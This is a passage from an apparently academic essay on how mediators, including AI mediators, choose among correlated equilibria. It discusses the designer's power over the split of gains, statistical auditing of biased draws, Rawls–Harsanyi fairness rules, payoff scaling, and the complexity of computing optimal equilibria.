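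The islanders have a remedy against a leader who cheats. If everyone can see the leader's actions perfectly, there are equilibria in which a self-serving leader immediately loses the position, because everyone expects everyone else to stop listening. If people see those actions only imperfectly, keeping the leader honest may cost them something. Myerson cites a model by Milgrom, North and Weingast in which judges stay honest if they are paid little more than the value of their time. How well the principals can observe an AI mediator therefore matters, and the auditing calculations below are not encouraging.

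A leader may also gain by giving up some authority. In Myerson's example, player 1 can spend money to improve an asset, player 2 can then pay player 1, and then they play the claiming game. Suppose player 2 is the leader and values the asset at 2, or at 10 if player 1 spends 4 to improve it. A leader who can still choose the equilibrium at the end will take the asset without paying. Player 1 foresees this and spends nothing, so the leader gets 2. If a rule fixed in advance lets the leader claim the improved asset only after paying 5, player 1 improves it and earns a profit of 1, and the leader gets 10 − 5 = 5.

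The designer of a mediator is in a similar position if the firms have to invest before they hear the advice. Firms that expect the designer to sell p to the highest bidder later have less reason to build products around the mediator. The designer might therefore earn more by publishing a rule and making it hard to change. But many rules would encourage investment, including some that are bad for B.

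### When a strong principal decides instead

In the political scientist Stephen Krasner's account of global communications, power lay with the states that were coordinating rather than with a designer. He argued that governments often agreed they would gain from coordinating but disagreed about which efficient arrangement to adopt. Better information could not settle that disagreement, and the distribution of national power decided the outcome.

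States formed no international regime for radio broadcasting or remote sensing (observing the earth from satellites), where power was lopsided and they disagreed about basic principles. They created regimes for telecommunications and the allocation of radio frequencies because no state could settle the distribution alone. The principles and rules of those regimes then changed as national capabilities changed.

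In these cases, the players' strength decides the division, and an institution records the result. The same can happen with a mediator. If firm A can irrevocably adopt X before B chooses, B's best response is to adopt X too, and A gets 4 whatever p the designer intended. A large customer might also tell the designer which p to use. The designer therefore has independent leverage only where no principal can settle the matter alone or controls the designer.

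### What the choice is worth in the standards game

Along the efficient line, A's payoff rises from 2 to 4 as B's falls from 2 to 1. If these payoffs are money, A would pay the designer up to 2 for X instead of Y, and B would pay up to 1 for Y instead of X.

Suppose the designer sells the choice in an open auction. B drops out when the price reaches 1, so A wins by paying slightly more than that. After the payment, A has about 3, B has 1, and the designer has about 1. A fair coin would give A an expected 3 and B an expected 1.5, so the auction leaves A no better off than the coin would and B worse off by 0.5. If the designer instead makes A a single offer and can credibly threaten to choose Y, A might pay almost 2 and end up with little more than 2. Both firms would then prefer a fair coin and a ban on payments.

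The designer could earn more by threatening, like Deioces, to withdraw. If the firms then fell back to the mixed equilibrium, with payoffs of 4/3 and 2/3, A would pay up to 8/3 for a mediator with p = 1 and B would pay up to 1/3. These payments add up to 3, the whole gain from mediation. At most 2 of that reflects the choice between equilibria, and the rest is the value of having any mediator at all.

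Because A's stake is twice B's, a designer who sells to the highest bidder always chooses X, and so does an honest designer who maximizes the total payoff. Both make the same recommendations, so an observer can tell them apart only by the payments.

### What the game itself rules out

The designer has no power over the division if the game leaves only one outcome to choose. *Delegation in Strategic Environments and Equilibrium Uniqueness* (2026) studies when this happens in games where players can delegate their actions to an intermediary, and proves that if only one outcome is sustainable, it must be a pure Nash equilibrium.

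The paper describes a class of games in which each player has a safe action that guarantees a certain payoff whatever the others do, and the total payoff is highest when everyone plays safe. Suppose two players can each guarantee themselves 3. The total is 6 if both play safe and lower otherwise, so under any other plan at least one player expects less than 3 and refuses to delegate. In the standards game, by contrast, A can guarantee itself only 4/3 and B only 2/3. Every point on the efficient line gives both firms more than that, so the designer can choose any p.

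Where many outcomes remain, the obedience constraints limit what a mediator can recommend but can still allow a lot of harm. *The Price of Mediation* defines the price of mediation as the total payoff in the worst correlated equilibrium divided by the total in the worst Nash equilibrium. A value of 1 means that even a malicious mediator cannot push the total below what the players might reach on their own, and lower values mean more harm.

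Aumann's game illustrates the measure. A good mediator uses the cards top-left, bottom-left and bottom-right. A bad mediator replaces bottom-left, where both players get 4, with top-right, where both get 0.

| Advice | What the player can infer | Payoff from following | Payoff from switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row hears "top" | Column heard "left" or "right", equally likely | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Row hears "bottom" | Column heard "right" | 1 | 0 |
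| Column hears "left" | Row heard "top" | 1 | 0 |
| Column hears "right" | Row heard "top" or "bottom", equally likely | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Neither player can gain by disobeying, yet each expects a payoff of only 2. Their total is 4, compared with 5 in the worst Nash equilibrium, so the price of mediation is at most 4/5. For games with two players, two actions each and no negative payoffs, the paper proves that the price of mediation is always above 2/3 but can be arbitrarily close to it. With a third action for each player, it can be arbitrarily close to zero. The paper also gives a game with costs instead of payoffs, in which each player has three actions. The only Nash equilibrium costs the players nothing, but a mediator can keep them obeying a plan with an expected total cost of 3.6.

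Such results matter for honest designers too, because finding the best plan can require a lot of information or computing time, and designers often settle for rules of thumb. In the standards game, however, the price of mediation is exactly 1, because the worst correlated equilibrium is the mixed Nash equilibrium, with a total payoff of 2. Every plan on the efficient line has a total of 4 + p, so moving p from 0 to 1 raises the total while halving B's payoff. The price of mediation can detect a loss in the total but not favoritism toward one player.

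Schelling compared a mediator to the white line down the middle of a road. The line could be well off-center before the drivers with less room would do better to ignore it. Anbarcı, Feltovich and Gürdal (2018), in *Payoff inequity reduces the effectiveness of correlated–equilibrium recommendations*, quote this remark but model players who may ignore recommendations sooner because they dislike getting less than the other player. Such a player's utility is their own payoff minus α times any amount by which the other player is ahead, where α measures the strength of the dislike.

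In the standards game, B gets 1 − 3α from following the advice "X" and 0 from causing a mismatch, so B refuses if α is above 1/3. Anbarcı and colleagues cite estimates that about 40% of people have an α above 1/2. If B were drawn from that population, a designer who always chose X would often fail to coordinate the players, which would hurt A as well. A company that cares only about profit has an α of 0 and would comply. In this model, the designer therefore has less power over people than over companies.

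### Leaving the mediator

Firm B's strongest protest is to stop using the mediator, and how much B loses by leaving depends on what A does next. If both firms leave and play the mixed equilibrium, B's expected payoff is 2/3, which is less than the 1 it gets from the mediator even at p = 1. If only B leaves and A keeps following the mediator, B has to guess which recommendation A received. B's best guess gives it an expected payoff equal to the larger of p and 2 − 2p, whereas staying gives it 2 − p. At p = 0.5, B therefore loses 0.5 per decision by leaving. At p = 1, B's departure changes neither firm's payoff, because A still adopts X and B's best response is to do the same.

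The option to leave restrains the designer only if a principal could earn more elsewhere than under some equilibrium the designer might choose. Suppose A could earn 2.5 and B could earn 1.25 by working with other partners. A stays only if 2 + 2p is at least 2.5, and B stays only if 2 − p is at least 1.25. The designer can then choose p only between 0.25 and 0.75, half the original range.

In *Power and Political Institutions*, Moe distinguishes voluntary exchange from politics by whether people can exit. People who expect to lose from a private deal can walk away, so the deals that remain should benefit everyone involved. People who lose a democratic vote cannot walk away unless they leave the country, and the winners can impose institutions that make the losers worse off. Moe complains that political theorists often explain politics as if it were voluntary exchange, and so treat institutions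 as cooperation when they may also be instruments of power.

A mediator resembles a private deal when two firms try it for a month, but it is closer to a political arrangement when a regulator requires it or when all of a firm's suppliers already coordinate through it.

A skeptic could reply that even at p = 1 the mediator gives B 1/3 more than the mixed equilibrium would, and that a designer who makes everybody better off has no power over them worth worrying about. That argument uses the absence of a mediator as the baseline. If the baseline is a fair coin, B loses 0.5 and A gains 1. The designer could have used the fair coin just as easily, and B could do nothing to bring it about. It seems reasonable to call that power, although the designer can change only the size of B's gain and cannot make B worse off than it would be without a mediator.

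### Switching to a rival mediator

Competition normally limits a seller's power, but a mediator is useful to a firm only if the other firm follows it too. Suppose one mediator always recommends X and a rival always recommends Y. The firms get (4, 1) if both follow the first, (2, 2) if both follow the second, and (0, 0) if they follow different mediators. Choosing a mediator is therefore the same game as choosing a standard.

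Less extreme rivals produce the same problem. Let one mediator use p = 0.8 and the other p = 0.2.

| | B follows the first | B follows the second |
|---|---|---|
| **A follows the first** | 3.6, 1.2 | 0.96, 0.48 |
| **A follows the second** | 0.96, 0.48 | 2.4, 1.8 |

The off-diagonal cells assume that the mediators draw independently. In each, both firms hear X with probability 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 and both hear Y with the same probability. If both firms already follow the first mediator, B would prefer that both follow the second, but its payoff would fall from 1.2 to 0.48 if it switched alone. An established mediator can therefore keep its customers on terms that one of them dislikes. Myerson similarly describes choosing a leader as a coordination problem that people have to solve before the leader can solve their other coordination problems.

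The principals could vote on the mediator. In one part of their benchmark, Tewolde and colleagues let language models propose mediators and then approve as many of the proposals as they like. The mediator with the most approvals wins, and a random draw breaks ties. In their sample prompt, the two players have proposed identical mediators, so there is no disagreement to settle.

In the standards game, A would propose p = 1 and B would propose p = 0. If each firm approved only its own proposal, the tie-break would decide, which would in effect be a fair coin toss. A vote can take the selection away from the mediator's designer, but someone still has to design the voting procedure, and whoever did so here would have chosen the coin toss.

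Reputation gives a designer another reason for restraint. In an experiment by Cooper, Hamman and Weber (2020), *Fool Me Once*, a leader with private information advised followers whether to invest in a joint venture that often benefited the leader more than them. Leaders sometimes passed up advice that might have profited them, to keep their credibility. In another experiment, *How Effective is Advice from Interested Parties?*, an adviser outside the game recommended which action the players should coordinate on. Players followed the advice less when the adviser had a financial stake in it, even though they all wanted to coordinate. A designer who openly takes payments from A might therefore lose some of the influence that A is paying for. That gives the designer a reason to keep the payments secret, in which case restraint depends on whether B can find out.

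### Auditing the draws

Suppose the designer promises p = 0.5 but uses p = 0.55. A gains an extra 0.1 per round and B loses 0.05. B can count how often the mediator recommends X, but a fair coin also produces uneven runs. Let B use a test that wrongly accuses an honest mediator 5% of the time and catches this dishonest one 80% of the time. The number of rounds it needs is roughly

[(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45)) / 0.05]² ≈ 780.

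Firms that consult the mediator once a week would need 15 years to detect the bias. Halving the bias roughly quadruples the number of rounds needed.

| Actual p | A's extra payoff per round | Rounds needed | A's extra payoff by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.20 | 194 | 39 |
| 0.55 | 0.10 | 783 | 78 |
| 0.525 | 0.05 | 3,137 | 157 |
| 0.51 | 0.02 | 19,620 | 392 |

A patient cheat does better by cheating less. The smaller the bias, the more A collects in total before B has the evidence.

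Counting also fails if some decisions matter more than others. Suppose all payoffs are three times as large in every second round. The mediator could recommend X in the high-payoff rounds and Y in the others. The share of X would be one half, but A would average 7 per round instead of the 6 it would expect from a fair coin, and B would average 2.5 instead of 3.

The firms can avoid much of this by checking the process instead of the results. If they toss the coin jointly with a cryptographic protocol, a single recommendation that contradicts the toss proves that the mediator cheated. They could also inspect the software that makes the draw. Both methods work when the promise is as precise as "X with probability 0.5". They do not help B against a designer who openly announces p = 0.9, and they are hard to apply when the mediator's task is to find "a reasonable compromise".

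### Human and AI mediators in buyer–seller disputes

Most real disputes have no announced odds to check. Hale and Gratch (2026) studied one such dispute in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*. A buyer believes that an online shop sent the wrong basketball jersey, and the two sides argue about a refund, apologies, and the negative reviews they have posted about each other. All 164 human participants played the seller, and GPT-4o played the buyer. An AI mediator built on 2025 versions of GPT-5 mediated 55 of the disputes, an untrained human mediated 50, and the other 59 had no mediator.

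Before the dispute, each seller divided 100 points among the issues to show how much they cared about each. The AI buyer's points were fixed, with 57 on the refund. Both kinds of mediator could see both sides' points. A mediator needs this information to find good trades but can also use it to favor one side, so the principals might misstate their priorities. The AI mediator was instructed to be neutral and to guide the parties toward a voluntary agreement.

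Across the three conditions, between 47% and 58% of disputes ended with one side walking away, and the differences between conditions could be due to chance. The AI did better than the human mediators in disputes where the two sides cared about different things and so had more to gain from trading concessions. For each standard deviation increase in this potential gain, the AI's advantage grew by 0.39 standard deviations for the seller's score (p = 0.04), 0.27 for the buyer's (p = 0.16) and 0.37 for the two combined (p = 0.056). Only the seller's result was statistically significant, though the combined result just missed the usual threshold.

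The clearest gains went to the human sellers, but the two estimates are close, and the experiment does not show that sellers gained more than buyers. It also does not establish whether the AI mediator favored anyone, even though the researchers knew both sides' priorities and had 105 mediated disputes to compare. A company that could see only its own disputes would find it even harder to detect a bias.

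The AI mediator also did more to shape the terms. It suggested a specific trade at 38% of its opportunities to speak, compared with 7% for the human mediators, who tended to say only that both sides would have to compromise. In one dispute, the AI offered two packages. In the first, the buyer would apologize, and the seller would remove a review and give a 20% store credit. In the second, the buyer would return the jersey for a full refund and pay the shipping, and both sides would post neutral updates. The packages divided the gains differently, and naming them gave the parties something definite to settle on. Hale and Gratch suggest that such proposals may explain the joint gains, though their experiment could not confirm it. If they are right, the proposals that make the mediator useful also give it influence over the division, and a designer could not easily remove that influence without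 making the mediator less useful.

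## Choosing by total welfare or by the worst-off player

A designer who takes no payments and wants to treat both firms fairly must still give the mediator a selection rule. The simplest rules compare the principals' payoffs with one another. In the standards game, different rules of this kind lead to opposite ends of the efficient line.

### Three rules

Write u₁, …, uₙ for the expected payoffs of n principals under some correlated equilibrium. The mediator could choose among equilibria in any of these ways:

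| Rule | What the mediator does | Choice in the standards game | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | Maximizes u₁ + … + uₙ | p = 1 | 4, 1 |
| Minimum | Maximizes the smallest of the uᵢ | p = 0 | 2, 2 |
| Difference | Minimizes the largest uᵢ minus the smallest | p = 0 | 2, 2 |

The firms' payoffs are 2 + 2p and 2 − p. Their sum, 4 + p, is highest at p = 1. The lower payoff, 2 − p, is highest at p = 0, where the difference between the payoffs, 3p, is zero. Economists call the rule that maximizes the sum utilitarian and the rule that maximizes the lower payoff maximin or egalitarian. Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues (2022), in *Correlated Equilibria and Fairness in Concurrent Stochastic Games*, added a third rule, minimizing the difference, to a program that computes equilibria, under the name "social fairness".

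The sum rule never chooses a compromise in the standards game. *Extreme Equilibria* (Rudov, Sandomirskiy and Yariv, 2026) explains that an objective that is linear in the probabilities, such as an expected sum, is highest only at a corner of the set of correlated equilibria, unless there is an exact tie. On the efficient line, the corners are "always X" and "always Y". Weighting the firms unequally does not produce a compromise either. If A's payoff has weight w and B's has weight 1 − w, the weighted sum is 2 + (3w − 1)p, so the mediator always recommends X if w is above 1/3 and Y if it is below.

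### Choosing without knowing one's position

The best-known argument for maximizing the sum of utilities is based on what people would choose if they did not know whose place they would occupy. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, imagines someone who has the same chance, 1/n, of being each of the n members of a society and who wants the highest expected utility. That expected utility is (u₁ + … + uₙ)/n, so the person prefers the arrangement with the highest average utility. If n is fixed, that arrangement also has the highest sum.

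In the standards game, someone equally likely to be A or B expects

½(2 + 2p) + ½(2 − p) = 2 + p/2,

which is 2.5 at p = 1 and 2 at p = 0. Both firms would therefore accept p = 1 if they had to agree before learning their roles. Real firms know their roles, of course. Harsanyi's point is that a preference counts as a moral judgment only if the person makes a serious effort to set that knowledge aside.

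The philosopher John Rawls used a similar thought experiment in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and came to a different conclusion. He imagined people agreeing on the basic institutions of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own wealth, talents or interests. He argued that they would have no evidence for assigning probabilities, so they should judge each arrangement by its worst position. By that standard, p = 0 is better than p = 1, because a firm gets 2 in either role at p = 0 but might get only 1 at p = 1.

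Harsanyi replied that people act on probabilities even when they decline to state them. A person who judges every option by its worst outcome behaves as if that outcome were almost certain. He gave the example of someone who turns down an excellent job in Chicago for a poor one in New York because the flight to Chicago might crash.

That example concerns decisions under uncertainty, but the minimum rule can rest on other grounds. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) insisted that maximin as a standard of fair distribution is very different from maximin as a rule for risky choices, and he argued for the first without relying on the second. He appealed partly to Kant's principle that people should treat one another as ends and not only as means. On this view, a mediator that holds B to 1 so that A can have 4 is using B for A's benefit. Harsanyi thought this stretched Kant's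 principle too far, because denying someone a resource they had no prior claim to is not using them. If it were, he argued, then giving priority to one person's minor need over another's important one would be worse. By that reasoning, a mediator that holds A to 2 so that B can gain 1 would be using A.

Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, traces the disagreement to different moral ideals, not to a mistake in decision theory. Rawls's model expresses autonomy, reciprocity and impartiality, while Harsanyi's expresses an impersonal standpoint from which one adds up everyone's utility. If that is right, a designer cannot choose between the sum and the minimum on technical grounds alone. Both men were also writing about people and social institutions, so a designer who borrows either argument has to assume that it applies to single decisions and to companies, whose payoffs are not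 anyone's well-being.

### What each rule can get wrong

If the firms bring the standards game to the mediator 100 times, the sum rule gives A 400 and B 100, while the minimum rule gives them 200 each. B might accept the sum rule if it expected to get more than A in other decisions. Suppose every second decision has the payoffs reversed, so that the firms get (1, 4) from one standard and (2, 2) from the other. Over two decisions, the sum rule then gives each firm 4 + 1 = 5, while the minimum rule, applied to each decision separately, gives each only 4.

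The minimum rule would also choose (5, 5) if the mediator applied it to the total from both decisions. The result therefore depends heavily on how many decisions the mediator considers together. But if A is a large company with more at stake in almost every decision, the sum rule will keep favoring A, and B cannot expect to gain later.

The minimum rule has the opposite fault. It gives absolute priority to the worst-off principal, however little that principal gains and however much the others lose. In one of Harsanyi's examples, two patients have pneumonia and there is only enough antibiotic for one. One patient is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would live a few months longer with the drug. The minimum rule gives the drug to the cancer patient. Similarly, if the payoffs from X in the standards game were (400, 1.99) instead of (4, 1), the mediator would still choose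 Y, even though A would get 398 less than under X and B would get only 0.01 more. If X gave B 2.01, the mediator would always choose X.

Rawls expected such counterexamples. He wrote that every theory is probably wrong somewhere, so the question is which one comes closest overall. Harsanyi replied that his examples challenged the basic principle rather than details, but he thought the two theories would agree in most practical situations. They disagree in the standards game, which is not an extreme case.

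The difference rule can make everyone worse off. Suppose X paid (4, 3) and Y paid (1, 1). Both firms would prefer X, and the sum and minimum rules would choose it, but the difference rule would choose Y.

Kwiatkowska and colleagues give an example with three cars at an intersection. Cars 1 and 3 can go at the same time, but car 2 would crash into either of them. A car gets 5 for passing safely and −5 for yielding to another, and all three get −10 if everyone yields. Crashes have far lower payoffs. The total is highest when only car 2 yields, with payoffs of (5, −5, 5). If the cars cannot coordinate, the Nash equilibrium with the smallest gap between the best and worst payoffs has all of them yielding most of the time, for about −9.3, −9.9 and −9.3. The gap falls from 10 to 0.7, but every car is worse off. A mediator can do much better by tossing a fair coin to decide whether car 2 goes or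 the other two do. Each car's expected payoff is then 0, although the total is 5 below the maximum.

A designer can avoid outcomes that are worse for everyone by applying the difference rule only to efficient equilibria. The minimum rule needs a smaller fix because it does not distinguish (2, 2) from (2, 3), which have the same lowest payoff. Rawls's fuller version breaks such ties by comparing the second-worst-off people, then the third-worst-off, and so on.

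### Why symmetric games cause less trouble

A two-player game is symmetric if, whenever the payoffs (a, b) are available, (b, a) are too. In the symmetric version of the standards game, one standard pays (3, 2) and the other (2, 3). If the mediator recommends the first with probability q, the firms expect payoffs of 2 + q and 3 − q, which sum to 5 for every q. At q = 1/2, the lower payoff is highest and the difference is zero. A fair coin is therefore best under the minimum and difference rules and ties for best under the sum rule.

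Stastny and colleagues extend this to all impartial rules, which are rules whose rankings stay the same when the players trade places. Such a rule must rank (a, b) and (b, a) equally, and a fair coin flip between them gives each player an expected payoff of (a + b)/2. The argument also requires that the rule never rank the average of two equally good payoff pairs below the pairs themselves. "Maximize the highest payoff" is impartial but fails this condition, since it ranks the coin flip below either pair when a and b differ, though it has little appeal as a fairness standard.

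In the standards game, the mediator can give A 4 and B 1 but cannot do the reverse, so it cannot average that outcome with its mirror image. The rules can still narrow the choice in some asymmetric games. Stastny and colleagues describe one whose two efficient equilibria have payoffs of (15, 10) and (1, 11), and they note that no impartial rule would choose the second. If p is the probability of the first, the players' expected payoffs are 1 + 14p and 11 − p. The sum rule chooses p = 1, and the other two choose p = 2/3, which gives each player about 10.3. Someone unsure which rule was right could therefore reject any p below 2/3. In the standards game, the rules choose p = 1 and p = 0, so the same reasoning excludes no value of p.

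### Changing the scale of the payoffs

Payoffs in game theory describe how a player ranks outcomes and gambles over outcomes, so tripling all of B's payoffs leaves B's choices and the correlated equilibria as they were. But X now pays (4, 3) and Y pays (2, 6), so the firms expect

A: 2 + 2p  B: 6 − 3p.

The sum is 8 − p, so the sum rule now results in Y every time. The lower payoff is highest at p = 4/5, where each firm gets 3.6. Both results differ from before, although nothing about the firms has changed.

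If B's payoffs are multiplied by k, the sum is 2 + 2k + (2 − k)p. The minimum rule gives p = (2k − 2)/(k + 2) for any k from 1 to 4.

| B's payoffs multiplied by | Sum rule chooses | Minimum rule chooses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | p = 1 | p = 0 |
| 2 | any p | p = 1/2 |
| 3 | p = 0 | p = 4/5 |
| 4 | p = 0 | p = 1 |

Higher payoffs for B help B under the sum rule and hurt it under the minimum rule, so a firm that reports its own payoffs may have reason to exaggerate or understate them. A designer could justify any p with the minimum rule by choosing a suitable payoff scale. In this table, the difference rule leads to the same choices as the minimum rule if the mediator considers only efficient plans. Without that restriction, at k = 3, a plan that mismatches the firms a third of the time and gives each 2.4 would do equally well under the difference rule.

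One remedy is to rescale each firm's payoffs so that its best outcome is 1 and its worst is 0. X then gives the firms (1, 1/2) and Y gives them (1/2, 1), so their expected payoffs are 1/2 + p/2 and 1 − p/2. These add up to 3/2 whatever p is, so the sum rule no longer distinguishes between the efficient plans. This is the exact tie that Rudov and colleagues set aside. Raising B's rescaled payoffs by 1% would make the sum rule always select Y, and lowering them by 1% would make it always select X. The minimum rule selects p = 1/2.

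This rescaling assumes that A getting its favorite standard matters exactly as much as B getting its own. Rawls criticized the practice of setting everyone's highest utility levels equal and everyone's lowest levels equal, and Harsanyi agreed that it rests on arbitrary moral assumptions.

Adding a constant to one firm's payoffs affects only the minimum and difference rules. Suppose B is a large company and the mediator adds 100 to its payoffs to reflect its existing wealth. A is now worse off than B under every plan, so the minimum rule chooses p = 1. The sum rule still chooses p = 1 because the extra 100 is the same under every plan.

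Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, distinguishes comparing differences in utility, such as A's gain from X with B's loss, from comparing levels of utility. The sum rule requires comparing differences, while the minimum rule requires comparing levels to determine who is worse off. He also shows that for payoffs that rank gambles, anyone who can compare levels can also compare differences. In a game with lotteries, the minimum rule therefore needs a common zero point as well as a common unit, while the sum rule needs only the unit. Bargaining solutions supply a zero point by measuring each firm's gain over its fallback.

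### Where a common scale could come from

Ng observes in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* that many economists reject comparisons of utility between people, but he defends them and argues that questions of distribution require them. Harsanyi points out that people make such comparisons all the time. For example, someone with a spare ticket to a Mozart concert will probably offer it to the friend who would enjoy it most. In his account, the giver tries to imagine having the friend's circumstances, tastes and life history. The comparison is meaningful because the same psychological laws shape everyone's preferences, but mistakes are likely, especially when comparing people from very different backgrounds.

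Rawls also objected to using the payoffs of game theory for this purpose because they come from people's choices between gambles, and he saw no moral significance in a taste for gambling. Harsanyi replied that the risks people will take for something show how much it matters to them. For example, someone who would take serious financial risks to attend university presumably wants very much to go.

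Money is the natural scale for comparing firms' payoffs, since imagining an exchange of places or appealing to shared psychology helps little with them. Firms can also often pay one another. If the payoffs in the standards game are dollars, A could pay B $1.50 whenever both adopt X, leaving each firm with $2.50. Both would prefer that to Y, so X would be the better outcome under both the sum and minimum rules. The rules conflict most when such payments are illegal or impractical, or when the mediator serves people for whom a dollar is worth very different amounts.

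Rawls defined the worst-off person as the one with the fewest "primary goods", such as income and opportunities, so he didn't have to measure utility. A designer does something similar by counting dollars or minutes of delay. These counts are easier to check than utilities, but someone still has to decide that a minute of one principal's time matters as much as a minute of another's.

### Before and after the draw

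Expected payoffs describe the firms' prospects before the mediator makes its draw. If a fair coin decides the symmetric game, each firm expects 2.5, but after the toss one gets 3 and the other gets 2. The loser may well ask for another toss, as in Myerson's example.

The sum rule gives the same result whether it is applied before or after the draw, because the expected sum always equals the sum of the expected payoffs. For the minimum rule, the timing can matter a great deal. In the game with B's payoffs tripled, p = 4/5 gives the highest minimum before the draw, 3.6. If the designer instead compares payoffs after each draw, the lower payoff is 3 when the firms adopt X and 2 when they adopt Y. Its average is 2 + p, which is highest at p = 1, so the mediator should always recommend X. In the symmetric game, the lower payoff is 2 whichever way the coin lands, so applying the minimum rule after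 the draw gives a fair coin no advantage over always choosing the same winner.

Both versions have merit. If there were one dose of antibiotic and two equally sick patients, the sum rule would rank tossing a coin and simply picking one patient equally. Many people would regard the coin as fairer, even though one patient will go without either way. But having had a fair chance does little to help a firm that goes bankrupt after an unlucky draw. For large decisions that the firms will face only once, a designer has good reason to consider the outcomes as well as the odds.

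When the game repeats, the firms can take turns. Over 100 decisions, flipping a fair coin each time to choose between X and Y gives A an expected total of 300 and B an expected total of 150, with standard deviations of 10 and 5. Alternating between X and Y gives them exactly 300 and 150. If B's payoffs are tripled, the mediator could recommend X in four of every five decisions and Y in the fifth, and each firm would get exactly 18 over those five decisions. The mediator can publish the schedule because its advice in this game doesn't need to be secret.

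Taking turns removes the luck, but someone has to choose the schedule, and each schedule corresponds to some p. Taking turns also works only if the decisions are about equally important and both firms expect to stay until their turn comes.

The order of turns matters if one firm is more patient. Suppose A values next year's payoff as much as this year's, while B values it half as much. Over two years, A gets 6 in either order. B gets 1 + ½ × 2 = 2 if X comes first and 2 + ½ × 1 = 2.5 if Y comes first, so starting with Y helps B without hurting A. *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar 1999 result by Lehrer and Pauzner, in which patient players can support cooperation by letting less patient ones benefit first.

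### Finding the best equilibrium

Whether a mediator can compute the best equilibrium depends on the game's size and how it is described. If a table lists everyone's payoffs for every combination of actions, the linear program mentioned earlier runs in time polynomial in the number of combinations, as *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) explains. The same method works for the minimum rule, since the program can maximize a number t while requiring every expected payoff to be at least t. But the table grows exponentially with the number of players, and twenty players with two actions each already have more than a million combinations. Many large games have a much shorter description, such as a road map with a formula for congestion. For these games, Barman and Ligett (2015), in *Finding Any Nontrivial Coarse Correlated Equilibrium Is Hard*, prove that it is NP-hard, and so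 probably infeasible in general, to find an equilibrium with a higher sum than the worst one. They prove a similar result for the minimum rule. Exceptions include symmetric games, which *A General Framework for Computing Optimal Correlated Equilibria in Compact Games* (2011) discusses. Games in which players move in sequence can be hard even with two players. Cheval, Horn and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity of the Optimal Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games*, report that a mediator that advises two players at each step can find the highest sum efficiently if the game has no chance events, but that the problem is NP-hard if it does. They prove that the problem is PSPACE-hard, which is probably harder still, when there are many players and chance events and the mediator gives all its advice at the start. A mediator that cannot find the best equilibrium has to use a shortcut,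 and its choice of shortcut affects who gains.

### Shared radio channels

In some applications, equal treatment reduces total welfare very little. For example, Kwiatkowska and colleagues analyze Aloha, a protocol for sharing a communication channel. Each user has one packet to send. If k users send in the same time slot, each packet gets through with probability q/k, where q measures the quality of the channel. A user whose packet fails waits for a random number of slots, and the range of possible waits doubles with each failure.

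The total expected time is lowest when the users send in a fixed order, but then the last one waits longest. Under the difference rule, a shared random signal picks who sends next. It gives every user the same chance at first and later favors those who have had fewer opportunities. All users then have the same expected time, and the total is less than 2% above the minimum. Without a shared signal, two users who want equal times have to randomize independently, so they sometimes send at the same time and both lose more time.

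The loss in total welfare is small because the users are interchangeable. In principle it could be zero, since the mediator could draw the fixed order at random before anyone sends. The standards game has no similar way to avoid the loss, and equal payoffs there reduce the total from 5 to 4, or by 20%.

The difference rule was also much slower to compute. In randomly generated games with eight players and two actions each, the program found the equilibrium with the highest sum in 0.3 seconds but did not finish applying the difference rule within 30 minutes. Kwiatkowska and colleagues attribute this to extra variables and constraints and to their solver, which they needed because they wrote the rule with if-then conditions. A linear program can express the same rule without such conditions by minimizing M − m while requiring every payoff to lie between m and M, so these running times are not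 a good reason to reject the rule.

### Airport queues

Im, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Coordination in Noncooperative Multiplayer Matrix Games via Reduced Rank Correlated Equilibria*, combine concern for total welfare with concern for the worst-off player. Their players are queues of aircraft waiting to land or take off. Every five minutes, each queue either occupies or yields each runway. Yielding delays the queue, and two queues that occupy the same runway both incur a huge penalty.

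The mediator minimizes a cost to which each queue contributes

max(cᵢ, c_max − Δ),

where cᵢ is the queue's own delay cost, c_max is the highest cost of any queue, and Δ is a threshold that the designer sets. If all the costs are within Δ of the highest, the objective is simply the total. A queue that does better than that earns no further credit for its advantage, so the mediator has more reason to help the worst-off queue.

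For payoffs instead of costs, the mediator would count each principal's payoff only up to Δ above the lowest. In the standards game, this gives p = Δ/3 for any Δ from 0 to 3. Setting Δ to 0 gives the same choice as the minimum rule, setting it to 3 gives the same choice as the sum rule, and setting it to 1.5 gives the same expected payoffs as a fair coin. The formula allows any compromise between the two rules, but in this game choosing Δ is equivalent to choosing p directly.

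Im and colleagues simulated two to seven queues and one to three runways, with 50 trials of each combination. Direct computation ran out of memory above 2⁹ = 512 combinations of actions, so they searched only among mixtures of Nash equilibria they had already found, which let them handle up to 2²¹, or about two million. Where they could compare the two methods, the average delay cost of the mixtures was at most 0.066% higher than that of direct computation. Their version that sampled Nash equilibria at random cut the average delay cost by 1.8% to 50.4% compared with an uncoordinated Nash equilibrium. The Gini index, a measure of inequality which is zero when all costs are equal, fell by up to 99.5%.

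These figures show how much coordination helped, but not what the concern for fairness added, because the comparison did not include a mediator that minimized only the total. A different queue might also be the worst off if the designer counted minutes per aircraft. As defined here, a queue's cost is proportional to the rate at which aircraft join it, so a queue that is twice as busy has twice the cost for the same wait.

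### Principals with different patience

Bahmani and colleagues study a single agent that acts for several principals and maximizes the sum of their payoffs. The principals take no actions themselves, so there are no obedience constraints, but the agent still has to decide whose interests prevail.

In their main example, Alice and Bob own a hotel that earns each of them $3 million a year. They can renovate it once, at a cost of $1 million each, after which each earns $6 million a year. Alice values a dollar next year at 2/3 of a dollar now, and Bob values it at only 1/3. The formula that Bahmani and colleagues derive gives these payoffs, in millions:

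| When the hotel is renovated | Alice | Bob | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 11.00 | 2.00 | 13.00 |
| After one year | 10.33 | 3.67 | 14.00 |
| After two years | 9.89 | 4.22 | 14.11 |
| After three years | 9.59 | 4.41 | 14.00 |
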